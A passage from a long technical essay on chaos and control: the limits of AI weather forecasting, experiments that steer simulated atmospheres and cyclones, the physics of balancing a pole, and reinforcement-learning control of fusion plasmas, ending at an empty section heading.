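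Something similar happens with real weather. Pangu-Weather consists of four networks, which forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Forecasters score a forecast by how well its departures from the seasonal normal match the ones that occur. A perfect score is 1, and by convention a forecast is useful until its score falls below 0.6. Pangu-Weather's forecasts were useful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps but only 2.0 days with 1-hour steps. With the 1-hour steps, small errors grew much more like they do in a physics-based model.

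Part of that drop may simply be accumulated error, because the 1-hour network has to run 24 times to cover a day and each run adds some error of its own. The network also produced small-scale motions that barely exist in ERA5, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues say they aren't claiming it shows the real butterfly effect. The toy atmosphere gives better evidence that short steps alone don't explain the change. Networks given only its slow variables mostly kept their slow error growth even with the shortest steps.

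The same researchers also trained networks to run the weather backwards. This is practically impossible for a physics-based model, because friction and mixing smooth out differences in the air, and reversing them makes even the smallest error grow rapidly. Yet a network trained on ERA5 could usefully reconstruct the past for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the matching network that predicted the future. Evidently the networks have learned a smoother atmosphere than the real one. This helps them forecast large patterns, but they leave out the errors that Lorenz thought would eventually set the limit, so they are a poor basis for estimating how far ahead anyone could forecast with better instruments.

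### Accurate for 33 days, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim claim to have gone well beyond the two-week limit. They searched for a starting state that would have made GraphCast's forecasts accurate for much longer.

1. Start GraphCast from the ERA5 record for a given moment and compare its forecast with what the weather went on to do.
2. Calculate how a slight change to each number in the starting state would affect the total error.
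3. Change all the numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and run the forecast again.
4. Repeat this hundreds of times, gradually lengthening the forecast from 2 days to 14.

They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. The tuning cut the squared error at ten days by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. Without squaring, the typical error fell by a little over 60 per cent. For 61 of the dates, they extended the tuning to 32 days. Those forecasts were useful by the 0.6 convention for 27.5 days, and detectably better than the untuned ones for 33 days.

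Nobody can use this method to forecast next month's weather, because step 1 requires a record of that weather. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this, and leave open whether anyone could find such starting states in time. The average correction over all 732 cases could be applied without hindsight, but adding it to every starting state reduced the error by only 1 to 2 per cent. Nearly all of the gain came from adjustments specific to the day.

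Those adjustments also had to be extremely fine. Ordinary 32-bit numbers hold about seven significant digits, far more than any thermometer or wind gauge can measure, but the researchers found them too coarse for tuning much beyond 14 days and had to switch to 64-bit numbers for the longer forecasts.

The result's implications for the atmosphere are less clear. Vonich and Hakim checked their forecasts against real weather, not another run of the same model. They argue that the large patterns must therefore be predictable for at least this long, and that small errors may affect them only weakly. If so, the networks' failure to reproduce the butterfly effect would not be a serious flaw.

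But a starting state can improve GraphCast's forecast without describing the atmosphere more accurately. The researchers could adjust about ten million numbers, and some of the changes may have cancelled GraphCast's own mistakes. To check, they gave the tuned starting states to Pangu-Weather. Four days ahead, the tuning cut GraphCast's error by 62 per cent but Pangu-Weather's by only 21 per cent, and it made some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts worse. The comparison is a little unfair, since Pangu-Weather uses only one of the two moments that GraphCast starts from and ignores some of the variables. Some of the correction also seems real, because on average it strengthened the circulation of air between the equator and the subtropics, which other studies have found to be too weak in ERA5. Even so, a more accurate starting state should have helped the two models more equally.

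GraphCast's lack of a butterfly effect weakens the argument further. Suppose Lorenz was right, and small motions that nobody could have observed on 1 March changed the large weather patterns by 25 March. Someone who already knows the weather on 25 March can still look for a large-scale change to the starting state that leads the model to the same patterns, and the model will stay close to them because its small-scale errors don't grow explosively. The experiment would then succeed whether or not the barrier exists. A better test, which Vonich and Hakim suggest as future work, would be to run the tuned states in a physics-based model that does have small, fast motions. For now, their result shows that GraphCast can follow the real weather for a month when someone with hindsight picks the starting state.

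### What forecasters can do now

Beucler and colleagues report that AI models rival the best physics-based models up to about two weeks ahead, and have begun to rival them at about a month when forecasting probabilities instead of a single outcome. According to Chen and colleagues, AI models also run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. Major forecasting centres now use them alongside physics-based models.

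Hurricane forecasts show how much room there was for improvement at short range. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. AFP (2026), in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, reports that a Google DeepMind model described in *Nature* in August 2026 makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, compared the model with the center's official forecasts for the season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30 per cent at five days, and their strength about as well. The atmosphere didn't become less chaotic in those years, so earlier forecasts at this range must have been well short of what was possible.

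Longer-range forecasts have less room to improve. If today's best single forecasts are useful for nine or ten days, and starting errors ten times smaller would extend them to about 15, then a very large improvement in observation would add five or six days. A superintelligence might find better ways to observe and model the atmosphere, but if Lorenz was right, it could not forecast the weather on a particular afternoon two months away. Lawrence's claim that more computing power stops helping beyond some point is close to correct here, although the limit depends on what one wants to predict.

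Even within their normal range, AI models can do worse than physics-based models on record-breaking events, because nothing similar appears in their training data, as Beucler and colleagues note. For Typhoon Saola in 2023, Pangu-Weather and DeepMind's GenCast predicted the storm's path realistically for the first few days but predicted its intensity poorly. A small additional model, trained to estimate intensity from the surrounding conditions, recovered much of the missing skill.

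### Managing without a long forecast

People mostly cope with unpredictable weather by changing how they respond to it. A forecast is useful if it gives them more time than they need to respond. If a town needs two days to evacuate, a good three-day forecast is enough, and a thirty-day forecast would add little. But if the town needs three days to evacuate, an extra day of reliable warning matters a great deal.

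Forecasters can also estimate how far to trust a particular forecast. They run an ensemble, a set of typically 50 forecasts with slightly different starting states. The faster the results spread apart, the less predictable the atmosphere is at that time. If 15 of the 50 forecasts show a flood, the chance of a flood is roughly 30 per cent.

Palmer describes how ensemble forecasts have changed disaster relief. Agencies used to wait until a disaster had happened before they sent food, medicine and shelter, because single forecasts were too unreliable. Now they choose a threshold probability in advance and send supplies when the ensemble forecast exceeds it. In the simplest calculation, sending supplies early costs C and prevents a loss of L if the disaster comes, so acting early saves money on average when the probability of disaster is above C/L. If early supplies cost one million dollars and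 would prevent five million in losses, the threshold is 20 per cent. When the probability is just above that, nearly four in five shipments will prove unnecessary, but the agency will still save money on average over many storms.

Some things remain predictable for longer because they change slowly. Lorenz noted in 1975 that if certain sea temperatures go with certain kinds of weather, a forecaster can say something about the average weather for as long as the sea temperatures are predictable. That may be enough to say that a winter will probably be mild, though not which days will be cold. He added that a forecaster could predict that the next ice age won't have started a century from now, and would almost surely be right.

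People design structures that must last for decades to withstand the range of weather they expect. An engineer designing a flood wall needs to know how often floods of each height occur, not when the next one will come. A flood with a 1 per cent chance of occurring each year has about a 40 per cent chance of occurring at least once in fifty years, so a wall meant to last that long should probably withstand it. This approach works only while the past is a good guide to how often such floods occur. Greenhouse gases are changing the climate, and as Beucler and colleagues point out, nobody has records of weather under conditions that have not yet occurred. Engineers must therefore use physics-based models to estimate the new range, or build the wall higher than the records suggest.

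## Weakening a simulated storm with small repeated changes

Because tiny differences in a chaotic system soon become large, a tiny push in the right direction can have a large effect. Such a system can therefore be steered with little effort even though it is hard to forecast. NASA relied on this for the first encounter between a spacecraft and a comet. In 1982 its scientists wanted to reach the comet Giacobini-Zinner, which would arrive in 1985. A new launch would have been expensive, but an old probe was still in space with a little fuel left. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, 2006) explains that the probe's motion around the Earth and Moon was chaotic, so small manoeuvres were enough to send it past the Moon and on to the comet.

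Few forces act on a spacecraft, so planners could calculate its path far ahead. In most chaotic systems no one can calculate that far ahead, so a controller has to keep measuring the system and correcting it.

### Waiting for the right moment

A chaotic system never settles into a repeating path, but it keeps passing close to paths that it would repeat forever if it were exactly on them. Physicists call these paths unstable periodic orbits. They are unstable because the slightest error makes the system drift away. In *Controlling Chaos*, Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) showed how to hold a system on one of these orbits.

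1. Record the system running freely and find orbits that nearly repeat. This doesn't require knowing its equations.
2. Choose the orbit that gives the best results, such as the highest output from a chemical reactor.
3. Wait until the system comes close to that orbit by itself.
4. Slightly adjust something, such as a valve, to bring the system back towards the orbit.
5. Keep measuring, and correct the system whenever it starts to drift.

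Guinn's numerical example shows how little effort this can take. Each second, an object's new position in metres is the square of its old position minus 1.9, so an object at −0.9663 metres stays there. If the object is one millimetre too high, it will be 1.9 millimetres too low a second later, and the error will keep nearly doubling every second. But if the controller changes the 1.9 to 1.8981 for that first second, the object returns to −0.9663 metres.

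Someone who can measure the position to within a millimetre can therefore keep the object within about two millimetres of that point indefinitely. With the same measurement, they would be able to forecast the object's position only about a dozen seconds ahead.

Small pushes are enough only where the system has a suitable orbit. To hold the object at zero, the controller would need a push of 1.9 every second, because the object naturally jumps from there to −1.9. The controller must also wait for the system to come near the orbit. In the two-variable system Ott and colleagues used as a test, their formula implies that limiting the pushes to a tenth of the size makes the average wait about 15 times as long. Random disturbances can knock the system off its orbit, and the controller then has to wait for it to return.

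Ott and colleagues point out that chaos can be an advantage, because small pushes can steer a chaotic system onto any of infinitely many orbits, whereas they only slightly change a system that has settled into one stable cycle. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) lists laboratory systems in which the method has worked, including a magnetic ribbon, an electronic circuit, a laser and a chemical reaction, all of which are far simpler than the atmosphere.

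### Keeping a toy atmosphere on one wing

Lorenz's three-equation model of chaos traces a path that looks like a butterfly. The system circles one wing for a while, then crosses to the other at times that are hard to predict. Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tried to keep the system on one wing. They used one run of the model to stand for nature and gave the controller only imperfect measurements of it.

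1. Every eight time steps, the controller measures nature, with a typical error of 1.4 in each variable. By combining the measurements with its earlier forecasts, it makes three estimates of the current state. The average of the three has a typical error of 0.32.
2. It runs a forecast from each estimate, in the best version for about 300 steps, or four loops around a wing.
3. If all three forecasts stay on the wing, it does nothing until the next measurement.
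4. If any forecast crosses over, the controller compares it with one that stays. It shrinks the difference between the two to a fixed size and uses it to push nature towards the safe path at each of the next seven steps.
5. It measures nature again and repeats the process.

An attempt counted as a success only if nature stayed on one wing for all 8,000 steps, which is more than a hundred loops. With four-loop forecasts and pushes to all three variables, the success rates over 40 attempts were:

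| Size of each push | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5% |
| 0.03 | 97.5% |
| 0.05 | 97.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.5% |
| 0.3 | 72.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.5% |

Larger pushes did worse mainly because of false alarms. Sometimes a forecast showed the system crossing to the other wing when it was not going to, and the controller pushed anyway. These unnecessary pushes were harmless when small but could cause problems when large. Pushes in random directions were ineffective at keeping the system on its wing.

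Comparing the pushes with the measurement error makes them sound smaller than they are. Miyoshi and Sun emphasise that pushes of only about 3 per cent of that error can be enough, but seven pushes of 0.04 can add up to 0.28 between measurements, close to the controller's error of 0.32 in estimating the state. A single push of 0.05 is about 9 per cent of the distance the controlled system moves in a step.

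The controller also needed some foresight, and rarely succeeded with forecasts shorter than two and a half loops, probably because it detected the danger too late. Over four loops, small errors in this model grow about 15-fold, so an error of 0.32 becomes about 5, still well below the distance between the wings. The forecasts were therefore useful for as long as the controller needed them, and by renewing them it kept control for more than 25 times as long as any single forecast lasted.

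### Preventing extremes for a hundred years

Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023), in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, used a larger toy atmosphere, with one variable for the weather at each of 40 places around a circle of latitude. Errors double about every 2.1 days. They defined extreme events as the 200 highest peaks in a century, or about two a year, and had the controller push whenever at least one of its ten forecasts reached a value that high.

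The controller's pushes ranged from less than 2 per cent to 17 per cent of the system's average movement in one time step. With the larger pushes and forecasts of at least four days, it prevented nearly all the extremes. Even the weakest combination, the smallest pushes with two-day forecasts, prevented more than 40 per cent of them.

The controller didn't need to push everywhere. When it could push at only one place, it prevented more than 60 per cent of extremes if that place was where the peak was forecast, but only about 20 per cent if it was chosen at random. Pushing at the 11 places nearest the forecast peak worked about as well as pushing at all 40. The controller also worked well with measurements from only half the places. Measuring once a day instead of every six hours reduced its success more and required much more force in total.

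However, the controller's forecasting model used exactly the same equations as the simulation it was controlling. Sun and colleagues say their approach cannot work if the model fails to predict extremes.

### Drying the air around a cyclone

In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to a much more realistic simulation. They simulated a tropical cyclone over a warm ocean with a weather model whose grid boxes were 5 km wide, and again hid this "nature" from the controller. The controller ran 100 forecasts with slightly different starting states and could act once an hour for 72 hours.

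A cyclone draws its energy from water vapour. The vapour condenses in the eyewall, the ring of tall clouds around the centre, and releases heat that keeps the central pressure low and the winds strong. The simulated storm's central pressure started at about 955 hectopascals, and the controller's target was 960, which corresponds to a slightly weaker storm.

Each hour, the controller used its 100 forecasts to find places where drier air was associated with higher central pressure an hour later. It could then remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air, within 500 km of the centre. The researchers didn't give it rules about how cyclones work, but it mostly dried the air about 250 km from the centre, near the most active clouds. The drying followed those clouds as they moved around the storm. The clouds in the eyewall weakened, the pressure rose and the strongest winds slowed substantially.

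To find out how little intervention would be enough, the researchers limited the controller to fewer and fewer grid boxes. In the strictest versions, it could act only where the expected effect, relative to its uncertainty, was close to the strongest anywhere. The controller failed to weaken the storm when the cut-off was 95 per cent of the strongest effect. At 92.5 per cent it succeeded, though it took longer than when it could act more widely.

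The areas the controller dried could be smaller than 1,000 square kilometres at each step. Hlywiak and Nolan calculated in 2022 that weakening a cyclone by cooling the sea would require treating about 100,000 square kilometres, and concluded that this was infeasible. The hundredfold difference is somewhat misleading, because the controller could choose a new area every hour, and areas of 1,000 square kilometres could add up to 72,000 over 72 hours. The controller mainly reduces the area that has to be treated at any one time, but the equipment must keep moving.

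The changes also involved a large amount of water. Sawada and colleagues removed about half a gram of water vapour per kilogram of air, in a layer roughly 500 metres deep. Across 1,000 square kilometres, that amounts to nearly 300,000 tonnes. They estimate that this corresponds to cutting evaporation from the sea by 25 to 50 per cent. Some chemical films can reduce evaporation by up to half under ideal conditions, but nobody knows how well they would work on a real ocean, let alone under a cyclone.

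The controller also had better information than any real forecaster. Every hour it received the wind, temperature and humidity at every second grid point (every 10 km) throughout the storm. The wind measurements were accurate to 0.1 metres per second. It forecast the storm with the same model that produced it, so its forecasts had no model error.

Sawada and colleagues say they aren't trying to show that cyclones are controllable. They tested the method on one simulated storm and left how often it succeeds to later work. They also didn't compare it with removing the same amount of vapour at random places, so it's unclear how much of the effect came from the storm's sensitivity to small changes and how much from removing the vapour that fuels it.

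### Project STORMFURY

From 1962 until the early 1980s, Project STORMFURY tried to weaken real hurricanes. American aircraft dropped silver iodide into clouds outside the eyewall, which was meant to freeze supercooled water (water that is still liquid below its freezing point). The clouds would then grow and compete with the eyewall, which would re-form further out, and the strongest winds would slow down.

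According to NOAA, the US agency for weather and ocean research, crews seeded four hurricanes on eight days, and on four of those days the winds fell by 10 to 30 per cent. Researchers attributed the failures on the other days to faulty seeding or unsuitable storms. That explanation made the theory hard to refute, because failures didn't count against it. Later observations showed that hurricanes contain too little supercooled water for seeding to work well, and that unseeded hurricanes often weaken in the same way.

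Researchers can't rerun a real hurricane without the intervention, as they can a simulated one. The project also had few storms to learn from. To avoid endangering anyone, crews could seed only intense storms with a well-formed eye, within range of the aircraft and with less than a 10 per cent chance of reaching land within a day. Senesac writes in *Almost Science Fiction*, a history for the US National Weather Service, that researchers would have needed several hundred trials to test the idea. The project was cautious because of what happened in 1947, when an earlier project seeded a hurricane that was heading out to sea. The storm turned round and struck Savannah, Georgia, and many people blamed the seeding.

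### What a more capable planner would add

Well-chosen pushes prevented nearly all the extremes in the toy atmospheres, while random pushes achieved nothing. A superintelligence might find more sensitive places to push, act earlier and need fewer measurements.

*Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera, 2026) used the AI weather model GenCast to find changes in temperature and wind that would reduce extreme rainfall half a day later. Planning each intervention took only about eight seconds. Across 219 events from 2022, the forecast rain in the target area fell by 31 to 85 per cent on average, depending on the strength of the intervention, and some of it moved to neighbouring areas.

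But searching harder for a good plan can also turn up plans that work only because the model is wrong. Ueyama and colleagues compared their method with one designed to fool weather models. The second method removed 95 per cent of the rain from the forecast, in some cases with no increase nearby, which isn't physically realistic. The changes found by their own method look more plausible and partly carried over to GraphCast, another AI model, but the team hasn't tested them in a physics-based model. AI models tend to reproduce the fast growth of small disturbances poorly, so they may not reliably predict which small changes will grow. A more capable planner could build better models, but it would need observations of real storms to check them.

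Better sensors would help even a planner with a perfect model. Ott explains that the pushes needed to hold a system on an orbit shrink only as far as noise and measurement errors do. Controlling a real cyclone would require detailed hourly measurements from inside a moving, changing storm. An intelligent controller could choose the most useful places to measure, but it can't work out the state of unobserved air from a few readings.

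Making the changes in a real storm is probably the hardest part. Ueyama and colleagues rule out reducing humidity over the open ocean because the sea would keep replacing the moisture, but the cyclone experiment requires drying the air there. A superintelligence might invent a practical way to do it, but it would still need machines in the right place that could stop hundreds of thousands of tonnes of water from entering the air and then move with the storm.

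## Balancing a pole and holding a fusion plasma: how fast is fast enough

Branwen claims that fast control can substitute for prediction. Balancing a pole, a standard test problem in control engineering, is simple enough to make that claim precise. An upright pole's tilt grows exponentially, as errors do in a chaotic system, although the pole itself isn't chaotic. The controller has to cancel that growth before the tilt gets too large.

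Take a light pole with all its mass at height l, standing on a hand that can move sideways. If it leans by a small angle θ, gravity tips it further with an angular acceleration of (g/l)θ, where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. The tilt therefore grows as e^(λt), with an error growth rate of

λ = √(g/l)

The tilt grows at a rate of about 3.1 per second for a pole 1 metre tall and 9.9 per second for one of 10 cm. If the hand responds after 0.2 seconds, the tilt of the tall pole has grown to about 1.9 times its initial size, and that of the short pole to about 7 times. The short pole is therefore harder to balance, even though tall objects usually topple more easily. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, invite readers to check this at home with an extendable pointer.

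### The longest delay a controller can survive

A simple controller uses only the tilt θ and the rate θ′ at which the tilt changes. It moves the hand to push the pole back with an angular acceleration of aθ + bθ′, where a and b set how strongly it responds to each. It can keep the pole balanced only if the delay in its response stays below a certain limit.

1. With no delay, the tilt follows θ″ = (g/l)θ − aθ − bθ′.
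2. With a delay d, the controller responds to old values. For slow movements, the old tilt is roughly θ − dθ′ + (d²/2)θ″, and the old speed is roughly θ′ − dθ″.
3. Substituting these and collecting terms gives (1 − bd + ad²/2)θ″ + (b − ad)θ′ + (a − g/l)θ = 0.
4. This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction, which comes to rest when all three brackets are positive. So a must exceed g/l, or the push is too weak to overcome gravity. And b must exceed ad, or the response to speed doesn't make up for the tilt being out of date.
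5. Together, these two conditions make bd − ad²/2 larger than gd²/(2l). The first bracket is positive only if bd − ad²/2 is less than 1, so the delay must satisfy

d < √(2l/g)

The shortcut in step 2 holds only for slow movements, but the exact calculation gives the same limit. Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019), in *Virtual stick balancing*, give the limit as √(4L/3g) for a uniform stick of length L, which behaves like a pole with all its mass two-thirds of the way up.

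| | 1 m pole | 10 cm pole |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the tilt in 0.2 seconds | 1.9 times | 7 times |
| Growth of the tilt in 10 milliseconds | 3% | 10% |
| Longest delay, √(2l/g) | 0.45 seconds | 0.14 seconds |

Kovacs and colleagues measured the reactions of 27 people. They took 227 milliseconds on average to press a button after a flash, and about 270 to correct a stick on a screen after it vanished and reappeared. Those reactions are fast enough to balance the tall pole but not the short one. Some estimates for real fingertip balancing are lower. *Intermittent Feedback-Control Strategy for Stabilizing Inverted Pendulum on Manually Controlled Cart* cites a range of 80 to 220 milliseconds. According to the formula, a person with an 80-millisecond delay could just barely balance the 10 cm pole.

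But nobody gets close to the limit, because it leaves no room for error. A controller that misjudges the strength of its response to the tilt by 10 per cent needs a stick more than twice as long. When Kovacs and colleagues added delays of up to 300 milliseconds to the stick on the screen, the shortest stick each person could balance grew roughly with the square of the total delay, as the theory predicts, but all 27 people needed longer sticks than the formula requires. They were beginners with about an hour's practice, so experts would probably do better.

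By the same formula, a machine with a 10-millisecond delay could balance a pole half a millimetre tall. Conradt, Berner and colleagues describe a machine that balances an ordinary pencil on its tip in *An Embedded AER Dynamic Vision Sensor for Low-Latency Pole Balancing*. Two cameras watch the pencil from right angles and report only changes in the image, so there are no full frames to process. *Towards Low-Latency High-Bandwidth Control of Quadrotors using Event Cameras* (2019) reports that the machine makes, on average, more than a thousand new estimates of the pencil's position per second. Each camera's processing runs on a small chip that uses 0.2 watts. The machine has almost no intelligence, but it beats every human at this task because it is fast.

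### What prediction can and cannot replace

A controller can get past the limit of √(2l/g) by keeping track of how it has moved the hand since its last reading and calculating where the pole must be now. Nagy, Milton and Insperger (2023), in *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track*, explain that this would cancel the delay completely if the model and execution were perfect. They add that perfect prediction is impossible because there are errors in sensing, models and muscle movements.

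Leong and Doyle calculate that, at some frequency, any controller amplifies these measurement errors by at least e^(λd), the factor by which the tilt grows during the delay. With a 10 cm pole and a delay of 0.2 seconds, a measurement that wobbles by one millimetre at that frequency makes the pole wander by at least 7 millimetres. With a delay of half a second, it wanders by at least 14 centimetres, which is more than the pole's height. With a delay of 10 milliseconds, the minimum is 1.1 millimetres.

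So prediction can make up for slow reactions, but the error grows exponentially with the delay. A superintelligence with human eyes and hands might balance a somewhat shorter pole than any person can, but it could not balance a pin, because better reasoning would not remove the factor e^(λd) by which errors grow during the delay.

It could still choose where to look. Someone who can see only the point halfway up to the mass can't always tell whether the pole is moving, because the pole may swing around that point while the point stays in place. By Leong and Doyle's formula, watching only that point multiplies the minimum amplification by nearly six. That is worse than shortening the pole from 1 metre to 10 cm, which multiplies it by nearly four at a delay of 0.2 seconds.

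People don't seem to predict more than they need to. Nagy and colleagues studied 31 people balancing a 90 cm stick on a cart that ran along a track. A model that responded to old readings matched their movements better than one that predicted across the delay. This was true of the 25 people who had practised for one day and the six who had practised for many. An earlier study had found that experts who balance a stick on a fingertip do predict. Nagy and colleagues suggest that the difference is in what people can see, since someone balancing a stick on a fingertip has trouble judging how far it leans towards or away from their face.

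### How much a controller has to observe

Besides a limit on delay, there is a minimum amount of information that a controller needs. Suppose it knows that the tilt lies somewhere within a certain range. A second later, that range is e^λ times as wide. One bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question, can at best halve it, so R bits shrink it by a factor of 2^R. The controller keeps up only if 2^R is greater than e^λ, which means that it needs more than

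λ/ln 2 bits per second

Engineers call this the data-rate theorem. The 1-metre pole requires about 4.5 bits per second and the 10 cm pole about 14. If a system is unstable in several ways, the required rates add up. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits several groups with versions of the theorem, including Tatikonda and Mitter, and Nair and Evans, who extended it to systems with noise.

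These amounts are tiny compared with the millions of bits per second that a cheap camera sends. But the theorem gives only a minimum, which applies to any controller, however intelligent. That minimum is enough only if the controller wastes nothing and receives each bit in time to use it.

The same reasoning applies to pinball, where each bounce makes an error at least five times as large. A player needs 12 × log₂ 5, or about 28 bits of precision, to predict twelve bounces, which means measuring the ball's starting conditions to within one part in 244 million. A player who could nudge the ball at every bounce would need only about 2.3 bits each time, enough to tell which fifth of the permitted range the ball was in.

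Over twelve bounces, the player still needs 28 bits in total, but feedback spreads them over many rough measurements, which are possible where a single extremely fine one isn't. The player can also continue for a thousand bounces without a better camera. On a real table, nobody can touch the ball among the disks, so the player must either supply all 28 bits at launch or keep the ball away from the disks.

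### Holding a plasma in place

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine for nuclear fusion research. Its magnetic fields hold a plasma away from the walls. A plasma is a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms. Unlike the cyclone in the control experiment, the plasma already has sensors and powerful magnets all around it.

A plasma that is taller than it is wide holds its heat better, so operators stretch it with magnets above and below, but this makes it unstable. If it drifts upwards, the upper magnets pull harder and the lower ones less, so it drifts further. The plasma is so light that it would hit the wall almost at once if its movement didn't create electric currents in the surrounding metal that push back against it. These currents soon fade, so the control system has only milliseconds to respond.

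If control fails, the plasma can strike the vessel and exert strong magnetic forces on it. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 of 251 recent runs on a Chinese machine ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma. Uncontrolled vertical movement caused 77 per cent of these disruptions.

Tokamaks have used feedback for decades, generally with a separate controller for each quantity. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes how a single neural network replaced these controllers on TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland.

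1. Engineers described the plasma they wanted, including its position, shape and current, as a score.
2. The network practised in a simulator, with thousands of copies running in parallel for one to three days. The simulator included the delays and noise of the real equipment. It also varied properties of the plasma that the network couldn't measure, so the network had to learn a policy that worked for all of them.
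3. During practice, a second, larger network estimated the future score that each action would lead to. A score 10 milliseconds away counted for about a third as much as an immediate one.
4. The researchers then ran the smaller network on the real tokamak without further training. Ten thousand times a second, it took in 91 measurements and set the voltages of 19 magnet coils. It had 50 microseconds for each calculation.

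The network held a plasma 1.9 times as tall as it was wide, with a growth rate of more than 1,400 per second. At that rate, a displacement grows by about 15 per cent in one control cycle of a tenth of a millisecond, and about fourfold in a millisecond. The data-rate theorem implies that the controller needs at least 2,000 bits per second. The sensors supply 910,000 measurements per second, which is plenty of information, so the difficulty is in using it soon enough.

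Nearly all the prediction was done during training, which produced a rule simple enough to apply in microseconds without calculating the plasma's future. In one test, the researchers specified only a steady position and current, and the network made the plasma rounder, which removed the vertical instability. Like the pinball professionals who keep the ball away from the bumpers, the network lowered λ instead of reacting faster.

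Once a controller is fast enough, extra intelligence may bring only modest gains in accuracy on a task like holding a plasma. In the Chinese experiments, Xing and colleagues found that a learned controller kept the plasma within about 1 to 5 millimetres of its target. The existing controller, which uses a one-line formula, was about as accurate, although it drove the coils harder. Extra intelligence seems to help more with designing controllers for new tasks. Degrave and colleagues used a learned controller to keep two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for a fifth of a second. They think conventional methods could probably have done the same, but only after a great deal of engineering work.

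### When waiting for the error is too late

Some instabilities cause damage too quickly for a controller to correct them. In a tearing instability, magnetic field lines inside the plasma break and reconnect in a new pattern, and heat leaks out. Under the conditions planned for ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France, a tearing instability often leads to a disruption before the controller can suppress it. The controller therefore has to forecast the instability early enough to prevent it.

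Physics simulations are far too slow to run during an experiment. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a neural network on past experiments at DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, to estimate the chance of a tear 25 milliseconds ahead. They then used this network as a simulator to train a second network to adjust the heating beams and the shape of the plasma. The second network was rewarded for high pressure as long as the estimated risk stayed below a threshold, and penalized otherwise.

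With conventional feedback, one plasma tore after 2.6 seconds and was lost half a second later. A retrospective analysis showed that the model could have given a warning 200 milliseconds before the tear. With the learned controller, similar plasmas lasted until the planned end of the experiment at risk thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7.

The most cautious setting, a threshold of 0.2, failed. The model gave a warning 300 milliseconds ahead, and the controller tried to reduce the beam power. But the power was already at the operators' minimum, partly because the cautious controller kept turning it down. The limit was meant to keep the plasma from falling into a less efficient state, and the controller had not learned about it in training. A longer warning would have helped only if the controller had used the extra time to do something other than reduce the power.

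In that session, all but one of the runs before the learned controller took over ended in disruption, while two of the later runs did. The second of those two disruptions happened because the tokamak lost control of the plasma's current, which was not part of the learned controller's task. This is encouraging, but it comes from a handful of runs on one machine.

Later work has made the calculation faster and applied the method to other equipment. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) describes a system that estimates the risk of tearing in 0.6 milliseconds and steers mirrors to aim microwave heating where it should prevent a tear. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) lists further studies of learned magnetic control on DIII-D and on tokamaks in China.

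As tearing shows, a controller can rely on speed instead of prediction only if it can still reverse an error once it appears. Otherwise, it must forecast at least as far ahead as its own response takes, though for this plasma a fraction of a second was enough.

### Late sensors and weak pushes

A fast computer does not by itself make a robot react quickly. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026), a study of robots run by AI models that turn images and instructions into movements, measured 33 milliseconds to read out a camera image and 15 milliseconds between a command and the resulting movement. The model's computing time adds to these delays. For a humanoid robot in *Reflex* (2026), the time from camera exposure to control signal was roughly 70 to 95 milliseconds, which is faster than a person but far slower than the pencil balancer.

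Performance can collapse suddenly as the delay grows. *Robotic Table Tennis* (2023) describes a robot that played about as well as usual until researchers raised the delay to 150 milliseconds, when it began to swing too late and hit nearly every ball into the net. In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026), a simulated car steered by camera reliably kept to its lane with delays of up to 150 milliseconds, but usually failed before the delay reached 225 milliseconds. An agent may therefore get little warning before it becomes too slow.

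An agent can partly make up for a delay it expects. In *Reflex*, varying the delay during training raised the robot's success rate at every delay tested. In one comparison, the robot succeeded 92 per cent of the time with a delay of 60 milliseconds, its best result, but only 83 per cent with no delay. It had learned to aim ahead, and it aimed too far ahead when its information was fresh.

Noise is a separate problem from delay. The table tennis robot became jittery when the researchers added moderate errors to its estimate of the ball's position. In the tearing experiments, a 10 per cent error in the measured electron density changed the estimated risk by about 20 per cent. Faster sensors are often noisier, so a designer can't always reduce both delay and noise.

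Weak equipment sets another limit, which the pole again makes exact. Suppose the hand can accelerate at no more than A. Once the pole leans by more than A/g (in radians), gravity tips it faster than the hand can right it. The pole keeps falling during the delay, so the largest tilt from which the controller can rescue a pole that starts at rest is

(A/g) e^(−λd)

If A is 2 metres per second squared, A/g is about 12 degrees. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, a person can rescue the 1-metre pole from about 6 degrees, but the 10 cm pole from only 1.6 degrees. An equally strong machine that responds in 10 milliseconds can rescue the short pole from more than 10 degrees. With the short pole, each doubling of the hand's strength makes up for only 0.07 seconds of extra delay.

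Equipment can also fail in ways that simple models leave out. The power supplies at TCV sometimes stuck at zero when a coil's current changed direction. Someone had to notice this fault before Degrave and colleagues could penalise currents near zero in training, which taught the network to raise the voltage and get through that region quickly.

### Correcting too much

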